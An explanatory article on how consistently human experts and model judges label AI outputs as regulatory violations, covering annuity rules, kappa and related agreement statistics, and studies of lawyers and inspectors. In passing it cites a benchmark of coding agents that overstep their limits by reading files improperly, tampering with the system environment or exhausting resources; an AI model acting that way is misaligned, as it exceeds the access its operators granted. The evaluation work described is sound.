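# How reliably humans and AI models label outputs as regulatory violations

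## What a violation label is and how agreement is measured

A violation label is a verdict that a text or action breaks a stated rule. Compliance officers have long made such judgments about letters, sales calls and trades. Evaluators now need them for the outputs of customer-facing language models in finance, health, privacy and other regulated fields, often in quantities too large for lawyers to read. Model judges therefore do much of the labeling. A model judge is a language model or trained classifier that reads a rule and an output and returns a verdict. When the outputs come from adversarial prompts, the main figure reported is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts whose outputs are labeled as violations. Labeling errors affect this rate, so it matters how often people and models applying the same rule agree, and whether their verdicts are correct.

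### One annuity recommendation

A chatbot might tell a 68-year-old retiree in Alabama to move $150,000 of savings into a particular annuity, an insurance contract that pays an income in exchange for money paid in. Whether the advice breaks a rule is a separate question from whether it is good, and a labeller needs quite a lot of information to decide.

The rules for annuity sales vary by place because American states adopt their own versions of a model regulation from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators draft common rules. In 2020 the NAIC added a duty to act in the consumer's best interest. NAIC (2025) lists 49 jurisdictions that have adopted this change, and New York is the only state not listed.

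Small differences between the state versions of the rule can change a label. The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Suitability Protection in Annuity Transactions* (2021) defines "recommendation" twice, once as advice that results in a purchase and once as advice intended to result in one. Under the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Suitability in Annuity Transactions*, either is enough. Because nobody buys anything in a safety test, a test transcript cannot contain a recommendation under Alabama's first definition. Under the second, the labeller has to judge whether a purchase was intended, presumably by the company behind the chatbot. Both states exclude general educational information, so an explanation of how annuities work falls outside the rule. Naming a product for one customer probably falls inside it, but many chatbot answers lie between these two cases.

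The label also depends on the speaker's legal role. The duty falls on a "producer", meaning a person or entity that needs a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. An insurer counts as the producer if no other producer is involved, so an insurer is probably responsible for what its own chatbot says. If the same sentence comes from a general-purpose chatbot, the labeller must first decide whether an AI company with no insurance licence should have had one. In Alabama, a securities broker who meets the comparable federal standards has satisfied the state rule.

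The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, draws a similar line. Its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside regulation, but that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. Since April 2026 the FCA has also allowed a category in between, "targeted support", in which firms offer suggestions for groups of consumers with common characteristics under a separate regime from individual advice.

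Alabama and Illinois both list fourteen facts about the customer, including age, income, existing assets, liquidity needs, risk tolerance and tax status. The producer must make reasonable efforts to collect this information before recommending anything. A test prompt might contain only three of these facts, so a chatbot may violate the rule by making a recommendation without asking for the others.

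Even a poor recommendation can be lawful. Alabama requires "a reasonable basis to believe" that the annuity effectively addresses the consumer's situation, needs and objectives, under the circumstances known at the time. The weight of each factor may vary from case to case, so two careful labellers can disagree about the same retiree without either misreading the text.

Some of the evidence is outside the conversation. The producer must give the consumer a disclosure form covering licences and pay before the recommendation, and must make a written record of the reasons for it. A labeller who sees only the chat has to assume either that these documents exist or that they don't, and the label can depend on that assumption.

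### Three meanings of "violation"

Evaluators use the word "violation" for at least three different findings. An output may itself break a rule, as when an insurer's chatbot recommends an annuity without asking about the customer's finances. An output may also help a user break a rule. For example, Alabama forbids insurers and producers to dissuade a customer from filing a complaint. If an insurance agent asks a chatbot to draft a letter that does this, the draft breaks no rule unless the agent sends it, but the chatbot has clearly helped. Finally, a model may have failed to refuse a prompt that the evaluators considered dangerous, regardless of what it wrote in response.

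*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,020 query-response pairs on topics from Chinese financial regulation. Three financial experts labelled the query and the response in each pair separately.

| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe query | 24.2% | 2.9% |
| Unsafe query | 44.9% | 28.0% |

Nearly three quarters of the queries were unsafe, but under a third of the responses were. The most common combination was an unsafe query with an acceptable response. Some acceptable responses refuse and others discuss the topic lawfully, so an evaluation that scored every non-refusal as a violation would count the lawful discussions as failures. In 2.9% of cases, the query was harmless and the model introduced the problem in its response. A test that checked only whether the model refuses dangerous prompts would miss these cases.

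The proportions describe only the benchmark, because Dou and colleagues sampled the pairs to a fixed ratio of unsafe to compliant cases and took some of the responses from models whose safety training had been removed. Their "unsafe" response label also covers two of the three meanings. It can apply to guidance on illegal fundraising, which helps a user break the law, and to unauthorised investment advice, which may itself be a breach.

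Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, describe a related problem in tests of coding models. Published prompt collections mix requests for working malware with requests for an explanation of how malware works. A model that refuses to write a keylogger (a program that records keystrokes) but will explain one has a different safety profile from a model that does the reverse, but a single refusal rate for both kinds of request would not show this difference. The problem is worse for a regulated firm, because giving the explanation may be legal.

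### A label is an opinion about the law

Only a regulator or a court, not a labeller, can settle whether a violation took place. In Alabama, the insurance commissioner alone enforces the annuity rule, and the rule gives customers no right to sue over a breach. A labeller who marks the chatbot's advice as a violation is either predicting what the commissioner would decide or giving an opinion on what the text means. An expert may believe that an output breaks the rule as written and still expect the regulator to take no action.

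Sometimes an official decision clarifies how a legal term should be read. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) cites the 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora, in which California's Attorney General determined that sharing data with advertising partners was a "sale" under the state's privacy law. Before then, someone labelling a privacy policy that promised not to sell data but also described advertising partners had to guess how "sale" would be read, whereas afterwards they could follow the Attorney General's reading.

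Britain has had no such decision on chatbot advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, asked several widely available models for specific financial advice and argues that the regulator's position deserves serious scrutiny. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, recommended that the FCA launch a short-term review within three to six months to test how the advice rules apply to conversations with general-purpose models. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the regulator could then amend its guidance, propose a change in the law or make no change. In October the FCA still placed general-purpose chatbots outside its remit and was asking their providers for clear disclaimers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to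 Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A labeller who follows the regulator and one who follows its critics could therefore give the same answer opposite labels, and each label needs a date because the FCA's position could change.

Evaluators handle some of the uncertainty with a rubric, the set of instructions and criteria that a labeller, human or model, applies. A rubric can specify the jurisdiction, the speaker's role and the facts to assume. The reference label is the verdict that evaluators treat as correct when they score a judge. They usually produce it by merging several experts' votes, and they have to choose how to merge them. A guard model is a model judge trained to flag unsafe content, usually against general categories of harm such as toxicity, so its training may not have included anything like an annuity rule. To learn how often a judge errs, evaluators have experts and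 the judge label the same sample, known as a calibration set.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two labellers give the same verdict. It has an obvious weakness. If almost everything is compliant, two people who mark "compliant" without reading will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

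Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two raters, A and B, label 100 outputs. Both label 20 as violations and 65 as compliant, so they agree on 85. A alone labels 10 as violations, and B alone labels 5. A has therefore flagged 30% of the outputs and B 25%. If their labels were statistically independent, we would expect both to say "violation" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of outputs and both to say "compliant" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

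Now let violations be rare. Both raters flag 2 outputs and pass 83, A alone flags 8 and B alone flags 7.

| | Both: violation | Both: compliant | A only | B only | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common violations | 20 | 65 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 60% | 0.625 |
| Rare violations | 2 | 83 | 8 | 7 | 85% | 82.8% | 0.13 |

Researchers often interpret such values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled American court decisions, reproduces the scale with agreement as "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" to 0.40, "moderate" to 0.60, "substantial" to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. The bands don't account for how common violations are, so the two raters' agreement drops from "substantial" to "slight" even though they disagree on exactly as many outputs as before.

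Kappa treats the two raters alike. If A is an expert whose labels serve as the reference and B is a model judge, four other numbers are more informative. Prevalence is the share of outputs in the set that are true violations, 30% in the first case. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true violations that the judge flags, 20 of 30, or 67%. Specificity is the share of compliant outputs that the judge passes, 65 of 70, or 93%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true violations, 20 of 25, or 80%.

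In the second case, specificity barely changes, at 92%, but sensitivity falls to 20% and precision to 22%. The judge missed eight of the ten violations, so kappa reflected a real failure that the 85% agreement obscured.

### When violations are rare

That case doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because the judge also got worse at spotting violations as they became rarer. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90% has a kappa of 0.80 against the reference when half the outputs are violations, but only 0.14 when 1% are. It agrees with the reference on 90% of outputs in both sets, but in the second only about 8% of its flags are correct.

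Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and it also occurs outside AI. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53, of which 52 were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the agreed ratings were changed to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the disagreements left the same, kappa rose to 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox may arise because one outcome really is much more common or because one rater strongly favours one label.

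Both seem to apply in *AStockArena* (2026), an audit of AI agents that make stock-trading decisions. Two sets of annotations gave the same coherence label to 1,221 of 1,293 records (94.4%). Chance agreement was 89.1% because most records were coherent, and kappa was only 0.49. Another label in the same audit had similar agreement, 95.9%, but a kappa of 0.93, which implies chance agreement of around 40%. The annotators also had different ideas of where coherence ends. Annotator A used the "partially coherent" label 15 times and annotator B used it 77 times, so at least 62 of the 72 disagreements were records that only B put in that middle category. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure that rare labels affect much less, was 0.94 for the coherence label, and anyone who saw only that number would have missed the disagreement.

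I would be just as careful with near-zero values, were they not so easy to dismiss.

 

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compares model judges with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 on tampering with the system environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to how seldom agents did either. That may well be right, but a judge that misses every violation can get the same kappa. If 2 outputs in 100 are violations and the judge flags 2 others instead, agreement is 96% and kappa is −0.02. The underlying counts are needed to tell whether a negative value is a harmless effect of rarity or the result of a judge with zero sensitivity.

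Young and Moody encountered this problem in four prompt collections where more than 99% of prompts belonged to one class. Agreement among their five model judges averaged between 85% and 99% on these collections, yet kappa was around zero. They reported raw agreement for these collections, with a warning, and kappa where the classes were better mixed. This is better than relying on one misleading number, but raw agreement on such a set gives little information about the rare class, which a violation test is meant to find.

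Cohen's kappa handles only two labellers, but Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, allows for missing labels and can take account of graded scales. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, for example, a split between 3 and 4 can count for much less than a split between 0 and 4. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the labellers' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled at random among the outputs. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rare labels can lower alpha too, because it corrects for chance in a similar way.

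### Agreement without correctness

When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no label that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. The 15 disagreements in the example above therefore mean 15 errors between the two raters, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 92.5%. Their agreement on the other 85 outputs doesn't prove those labels are correct, because both raters could be wrong on all of them.

If a rubric for the annuity case leaves out the definition of a producer, every labeller who follows it may mark a general-purpose chatbot's advice as a violation, with a kappa of 1, even though the commissioner might hold that the rule never applied.

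Replacing the labellers is a stronger test than asking the same ones again. Young and Moody replaced nearly their whole panel of model judges and found that the old and new panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both panels labelled. They take this as evidence that the distinction between requests for malicious code and requests for harmful knowledge is real. The agreement shows that the labels don't depend on the quirks of one panel, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because different models may have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

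Brackin had three language models vote on whether privacy policies contradicted themselves. The models confirmed at least one contradiction in the policies of 15 of 123 companies (12.2%). A run seven months later with different judge models gave 13.0% under the original protocol. No human expert has checked the verdicts, and Brackin reports their precision as unknown.

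## How often legal and compliance experts agree

Human experts could check verdicts like Brackin's, but they also often disagree when applying the same rule to the same text. Researchers have measured agreement among lawyers, law students, and restaurant and nursing home inspectors, and found that it ranges from little better than chance to nearly perfect.

### AI systems and the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a company has to assess whether a high-risk AI system complies with the law before selling it in the EU. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on such assessments, with answers supplied by human experts. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems across eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, and the prompts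 steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

The six annotators were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, all of whom listed regulation as a specialism. They attended a training session on the Act, and then three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (a very low probability of compliance) to 5 (a very high one). They could look things up, and they gave written reasons for their scores.

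Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, so the annotators disagreed roughly 35% as much as they would have by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low to support strong conclusions.

Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts. One had a bias of −0.917 points and the other of +0.600, so the first was far harder to satisfy. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786, meaning that the remaining four disagreed about 21% as much as expected by chance. This figure overstates how well the experts agreed, because dropping the raters who differ most from the rest nearly always raises agreement. There is also no evidence that the remaining four were right. Marino and colleagues kept all six in their analysis because they didn't want to exclude anyone after seeing the results.

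The largest single disagreement concerned a credit-scoring system and Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. One annotator gave the excerpt a 1 and the other two gave it a 5. Most disagreements were much smaller. Even for Article 10, on data governance, where the annotators differed most on average, the standard deviation of the three scores averaged 0.638. Scores of 2, 3 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0.47, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 have one of 0.82. The annotators could mark a score as difficult to assign, but few did, so their sense of difficulty was probably a poor guide to where they would disagree.

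Small differences in scores matter more once an evaluator turns the scores into violation labels, because this requires a cut-off. Of the 360 scores, 141 were a 1 or a 2, and another 65 were a 3. Counting a 3 as a violation rather than as compliant raises the share of scores labelled as violations from 39% to 57%.

Annotators might disagree more about real documentation than about these excerpts. They found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. But GPT-4.1 mini wrote each one from a summary of how the system should or should not breach the article, so a breach may be easier to spot in them than in a document from a company trying to look compliant. However, real assessors can also read source code and interview staff, which could settle some questions that an excerpt leaves open.

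### Hate speech under three countries' laws

In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three raters decide whether each of 100 tweets was prosecutable hate speech under the laws of Greece, Italy and the UK. This yes-or-no question is closer to a violation label. The tweets all came from a collection about immigrants and women, and crowd workers had already labelled them as hateful.

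The raters were a PhD candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and someone with a master's degree in European law. They worked from English translations of the three laws and also had to study other legislation before they felt able to judge responsibly. The task took each of them about ten hours.

| | Greek law | Italian law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average kappa between pairs of raters | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
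| Tweets all three considered prosecutable | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Tweets two considered prosecutable | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Tweets one considered prosecutable | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| Tweets none considered prosecutable | 48 | 58 | 59 |

Under Greek law, at least one rater considered 52 of the tweets prosecutable, but all three agreed on only four. The Greek kappa is less than half the Italian one. Low prevalence can lower kappa, but it doesn't explain this difference, because the raters cast 76 of 300 votes for prosecution under each country's law. Under Greek law, those votes were spread over more tweets.

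The scope of the laws may explain part of the difference. The Italian law doesn't cover gender, so a rater can decide without weighing anything else that a tweet attacking women doesn't violate it. But UK law can cover such tweets, and the raters agreed about as well under it as under the Italian law.

According to Korre and colleagues, the main difficulty was deciding whether a tweet incited violence, which is hard to judge from a single post without context. The raters also disagreed about what context they could use. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two raters saw no clear racial motive. The third considered the date, the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border wall, and concluded that the tweet was prosecutable. A rubric could have told them whether to take the political background into account, although whoever wrote it would still have had to decide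 whether they should. Other tweets might have supported a lawsuit for insult or defamation but not for hate speech, so the label depended on raters considering only hate speech.

Korre and colleagues cite a similar result from Germany, where Zufall and colleagues (2022) broke the legal question into smaller decisions about which group a post targeted and what conduct it involved. Kappa was between 0.52 and 0.70 for these decisions, but between 0.33 and 0.43 for the final label of whether the post was punishable. A disagreement about either the group or the conduct can change the final label.

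### Comparing the rules themselves

Two people agreed much more closely in *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), but they had an easier kind of question and weren't regulatory experts. They compared 101 pairs of requirements for drug companies, with one in each pair from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and one from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). For each pair, they decided whether the agencies required the same thing, whether they required different things, or whether one didn't address the matter. For example, the FDA recommends following gene-therapy patients for 15 years, while the EMA leaves the period to case-by-case assessment. The two people gave the same label to about 90% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.85.

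Wu designs systems for a company that processes regulatory documents with AI, and Zhou manages a product for running clinical trials. Neither has a formal qualification in regulatory affairs. Wu applied definitions of the three labels, while Zhou asked what a company sponsoring a drug would be obliged to do. The kappa therefore measures how well they agree when they frame the task differently, which is a harder test than giving two people identical instructions. But they are co-authors with similar jobs, so they may share assumptions that a regulator wouldn't make.

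Even within this small study, agreement varied with the type of question. Kappa was 0.98 on whether an agency had no requirement, and around 0.80 on whether two existing requirements matched. A reader can see that a requirement is missing, but has to judge how much a difference in wording matters. Wu and colleagues had also made the task easier by excluding pairs in which one requirement was much more general than the other.

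This study's kappa of 0.85 shows that people can agree closely on what regulatory texts say. It gives little idea of how well they would agree on whether somebody had broken a rule, because nobody in the study had to apply a rule to a set of facts, as a labeller in the annuity case must.

### Inspectors on the same visit

Officials who apply rules daily also disagree. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, ran a randomised trial with food-safety inspectors in Seattle and surrounding King County. For more than four months, half of the inspectors made paired visits to food businesses, where they scored health-code violations separately and then discussed their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, although they saw identical conditions.

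Ho and Elias (2019), who led the project together, report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that pairs of inspectors cited major items of the health code differently in 60% of inspections. Elias also ran the county's food programme. A single item can make a visit count as a disagreement, so inspectors may still have agreed on most items. For example, if an inspection covered 25 major items and the pair had the same, independent chance of agreeing on each one, a 60% disagreement rate per visit would correspond to about 96% agreement per item. That 96% could overstate the inspectors' reliability, because most of the agreement might concern items that neither inspector cited.

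Nursing-home inspectors in Kansas took part in a similar test. Lee, Gajewski and Thompson (2006), in *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process*, sent two teams to the same home at the same time, one from the local region and one from elsewhere. They measured agreement on the number of deficiencies with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in its simplest form is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{homes}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{homes}} + \sigma^2_{\text{teams}}}$$

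Here $\sigma^2_{\text{homes}}$ is the variance in deficiencies between homes and $\sigma^2_{\text{teams}}$ is the variance between teams inspecting the same home. An ICC of 1 means the teams always report the same number. The ICC was 0.87 for all deficiencies and 0.76 for serious ones.

The lower figure may reflect less variation between homes rather than worse judgment of serious problems by the teams. Serious deficiencies are presumably less common, so homes differ less in how many they have. If the variance is 8.7 between homes and 1.3 between teams, the ICC is 0.87. If the variance between homes were only 4.1 and the teams differed just as much, the ICC would be 0.76. In Seattle, inspectors were more consistent about "critical" violations, which have a more direct link to foodborne illness.

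The Kansas teams agreed less on individual citations. In many cases, they differed on how widespread or severe a deficiency was, or on which regulation the home had breached. Two teams could each report six deficiencies and have only three in common. Lee and colleagues conclude that the inspections are reliable in aggregate but only moderately reliable for individual citations. Similarly, two labellers evaluating a chatbot could report similar violation rates but flag different outputs, so the rates wouldn't help a developer decide which outputs to fix.

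### Lawyers reviewing the same documents

Lawyers make another kind of compliance judgment in large numbers during litigation. In the US, each side must hand over potentially relevant documents when the other requests them, so reviewers sort files into "responsive" and "nonresponsive". *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) compared computer classification with manual review. Contract attorneys had already sorted a set of documents to answer a request from the US Department of Justice. Two new teams of professional reviewers and two computer systems then classified documents from that set, and the study compared their decisions with the original ones.

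OrcaTec (2010), the company where Roitblat worked, says the result shows that the computer systems were at least as consistent as the human reviewers. It argues that if attorney review is a reasonable way to find responsive documents, any system that performs as well is also reasonable. That argument may be enough for a court that requires only a reasonable effort. It is less helpful for checking a violation label, because a system can be as consistent as human reviewers without either being especially accurate. Responsiveness also differs from violation, since a document can be relevant to a case and entirely lawful.

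### Strictness, interpretation and slips

Two raters may disagree because one is consistently stricter, because they read the rule differently, or because one made a careless mistake, such as overlooking a sentence. These causes need different remedies, but they can produce almost the same kappa.

| | Both flag | Both pass | Only A flags | Only B flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is stricter | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.55 |
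| Neither is stricter | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0.52 |

In the first row, A flags everything that B flags, plus 20 other outputs. The two may rank the outputs in the same order and differ only on how bad an output must be to count as a violation. In the second row, each flags ten outputs that the other passes, so a common threshold wouldn't be enough to make them agree. Kappa is nearly identical in both rows and doesn't show this difference, so a report on expert agreement should also give the counts for each rater.

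Officials can differ greatly in strictness. Ho and Elias report in a 2016 article that immigration judges in New York granted asylum in between 6% and 91% of their cases. The court had assigned these cases without regard to their merits, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain such a wide range, although a judge with few cases could land near one end by chance. They also report a range of 4% to 98% for judges who decide disability benefits claims.

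Whole agencies can also be lenient. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported on how often state nursing-home inspectors missed serious deficiencies or rated them too low. The rate was high in nine states and low in ten. These errors are known to be lenient, whereas Marino and colleagues' two outlying annotators could be called strict or lenient only relative to other people's scores.

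A rater's strictness may also depend on the consequences of the label. When King County began requiring restaurants to display a rating, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but a separate team that observed the restaurants without reporting to their owners found no matching improvement in food handling. Ho and Elias take this as a sign that the rating system made inspectors more lenient. A lawyer labelling anonymous chatbot transcripts penalises nobody, so might be stricter than a compliance officer whose label would trigger an investigation.

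Raters who are equally strict can still read a rule differently. In Seattle, two inspectors saw a restaurant prepare Caesar dressing with raw, unpasteurised eggs and disagreed on whether it was a violation. In New York, an inspector cited a cocktail bar for serving raw egg white because the warning on the menu seemed insufficient, and the health department later overruled the citation. Ho writes that inspectors differed in how they interpreted the code and in how large they thought a risk was. In a later account with Elias, Ho writes that the pairs in the trial agreed on the food risks but still cited different items. The two accounts may be compatible if the inspectors agreed that a risk existed but not on its size.

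In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two experts in human-rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the court would find a violation. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant relied on, they highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across the resulting 76 case-article pairs, the experts' agreement on which words to highlight averaged a kappa of 0.24, with a range from −0.03 to 0.56.

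Agreeing on which text to highlight is hard because the cases averaged more than 2,700 words and two lawyers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. One expert also highlighted more than the other, an average of 485 words per pair compared with 373, which would lower kappa even if they considered the same facts important.

Xu and colleagues divided the possible causes of disagreement into problems with the material and differences between the annotators. Problems with the material included legal provisions open to several readings, unclear accounts of the facts, and missing context. Differences between annotators included carelessness and personal judgment. They found that missing legal context was the main cause. For example, the experts wanted to know whether an allegation was the applicant's main complaint or a subsidiary one, and which of the several parts of Article 6, on the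 right to a fair trial, was at issue. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent would be a label for "breaks the annuity rule" that doesn't specify which duty the chatbot allegedly breached.

Slips are harder to identify, because a rater's mistake and an unusual reading of the rule look the same in a table of votes. Grossman and Cormack (2012) raise this problem in the subtitle of *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, "Difference of Opinion or Human Error?" One test is to return the output to the same rater some weeks later without showing the original answer. The rater will probably repeat a label that came from a firm reading of the rule and change one that came from overlooking a sentence.

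Asking for evidence can help too. Wu and Zhou disagreed on ten of their 101 pairs. The wording of the source papers resolved six of these, and the other four were borderline. But the sample is tiny, and the task involved much less interpretation than most violation labels, so we can't assume that a second reading would resolve the same share of disagreements about the annuity rule.

### Seniority and training

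In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), senior lawyers agreed with one another slightly less than junior lawyers did. Both groups, along with outsourced reviewers, checked ten procurement contracts from the US and New Zealand against a list of standards. Agreement was 0.719 among the senior lawyers, 0.765 among the junior lawyers and a perfect 1.0 among the outsourced reviewers.

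These numbers are values of Cronbach's alpha, which despite its name is quite different from Krippendorff's. It measures how closely the raters' scores rise and fall together. It doesn't correct for chance, and a rater who is always one point harsher than the others leaves it unchanged. It also depends on the number of raters. In its standardised form, for $k$ raters with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, it is

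$$\alpha_C = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

If the average correlation between raters is 0.46, alpha is 0.72 for three raters and 0.77 for four. One extra person in the junior group could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Martin and colleagues found, even if pairs of junior lawyers agreed no more than pairs of senior lawyers. With only ten contracts, the difference is weak evidence that experience lowers agreement and no evidence that experience raises it.

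Martin and colleagues treated the majority view of the senior lawyers as correct, and against that standard the outsourced reviewers had an F-score of 0.87. The F-score combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1. Since the outsourced reviewers agreed with one another on everything, they must all have made the same errors. They may have followed the list of standards very literally, or worked from shared instructions. Martin and colleagues worked for Onit, a legal-software company with a commercial interest in the comparison between people and models, but this has little bearing on the agreement among the human groups.

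The hate-speech study gives another reason not to treat agreement as a measure of expertise. Of the three raters, the PhD candidate in criminal law was the closest to a specialist in prosecution. Under all three laws, the other two raters agreed with each other more than either agreed with the PhD candidate. Under UK law, for example, kappa between the criminology student and the European law graduate was 0.61, while their kappas with the PhD candidate were 0.39 and 0.30. One person can't show how specialists behave in general, but if the PhD candidate was right more often than the others, a majority vote would sometimes have discarded the best label.

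There is better evidence on training, though not much. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed research on how governments make officials' decisions more consistent. They found almost no systematic evidence on training people before they start the job. There was more evidence on training during the job, but most of it came from other kinds of work, such as medicine, where training slightly improved doctors' performance. Marino and colleagues trained their annotators before they began, and Xu and colleagues' two experts used ten practice cases to refine the guidelines. Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so they show only that considerable disagreement can remain after preparation.

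Ho's trial had a comparison group and covered more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors carried out on their own. Inspectors in the peer-review programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

This suggests that labellers may benefit more from regularly discussing cases they disagreed on than from a lecture at the start. The trial doesn't show which part of the programme worked, because the inspectors also held weekly meetings and received new guidance on confusing parts of the code. It also measured consistency mainly by the number of violations each inspector recorded. Two inspectors can record the same number of violations but cite different ones, as the teams in Kansas did, and a higher number is an improvement only if the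 additional violations were real. Ho and Elias say that inspectors still differed substantially after the programme.

### Why the results cannot be averaged

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutable tweets, by country | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Facts that decide human-rights cases | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.24 |
| Documents scored against the EU AI Act | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.651 |
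| FDA and EMA requirements | Cohen's kappa | 0.85 |
| Contracts, senior and junior lawyers | Cronbach's alpha | 0.719 and 0.765 |
| Nursing-home deficiencies, all and serious | Intraclass correlation | 0.87 and 0.76 |
| Food-safety inspections | Visits with a disagreement | 60% |

The figures based on Cohen's kappa range from 0.19 to 0.85. An average of the whole table would be meaningless because its figures measure different things. Even on the same data, correct measures of agreement can differ widely. For the Greek hate-speech labels, pairs of raters gave the same answer for 68% of the tweets on average, all three raters gave the same answer for 52%, and the average kappa was 0.19.

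Studies that use the same measure may still not be comparable, because the choice of cases affects the result. Korre and colleagues used only tweets that crowd workers had already considered hateful, which left out the easy cases. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, is 0.15 for their Greek labels. Adding 100 harmless tweets that all three raters passed would have raised it to 0.28 without changing any of the existing labels. An evaluator can raise measured expert agreement in the same way by adding plainly lawful chatbot answers to the sample.

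Agreement also depends on whether labellers are judging a word, a tweet, a document or a whole restaurant, because a larger unit gives two people more opportunities to differ. An evaluator who needs to know how well experts agree on chatbot advice about annuities would learn more from having two experts separately label a sample of that advice than from any figure in the table.

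## How ambiguous rules split labels

Two careful experts may label the same annuity advice differently because the rule leaves the answer open. Training and discussion can bring their labels closer together, but the rule's text still won't settle some cases. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1950s, often using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

### The core and the edge of a rule

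In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that the meaning of a word doesn't settle even the core cases. Suppose residents want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't disturb the quiet or run anybody over. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright while waiting for a delayed train, and another settles down with a blanket and pillow but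 is arrested before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, but a judge who looks to the purpose of the law might release him and fine the second. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as claiming that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome.

Labellers can therefore split because they disagree about what a word covers, or because one follows the rule's wording while the other follows its purpose. In the second case, they can disagree even about a truck. Hart thought such worries were easy to exaggerate. As Pomona College summarises the argument, a law can be unclear in some applications without being unclear in general, and most laws are fairly easy to follow.

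David Turner turned the example into an online game that asks players whether various things break the park rule. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, Luu analysed the answers of 36,902 players and found 9,432 different sets of answers. Only 11.7% of players gave the most common set. The next two sets, given by 8.5% and 6.5% of players, differed from each other only on whether a broken-down wartime tank in a memorial breaks the rule.

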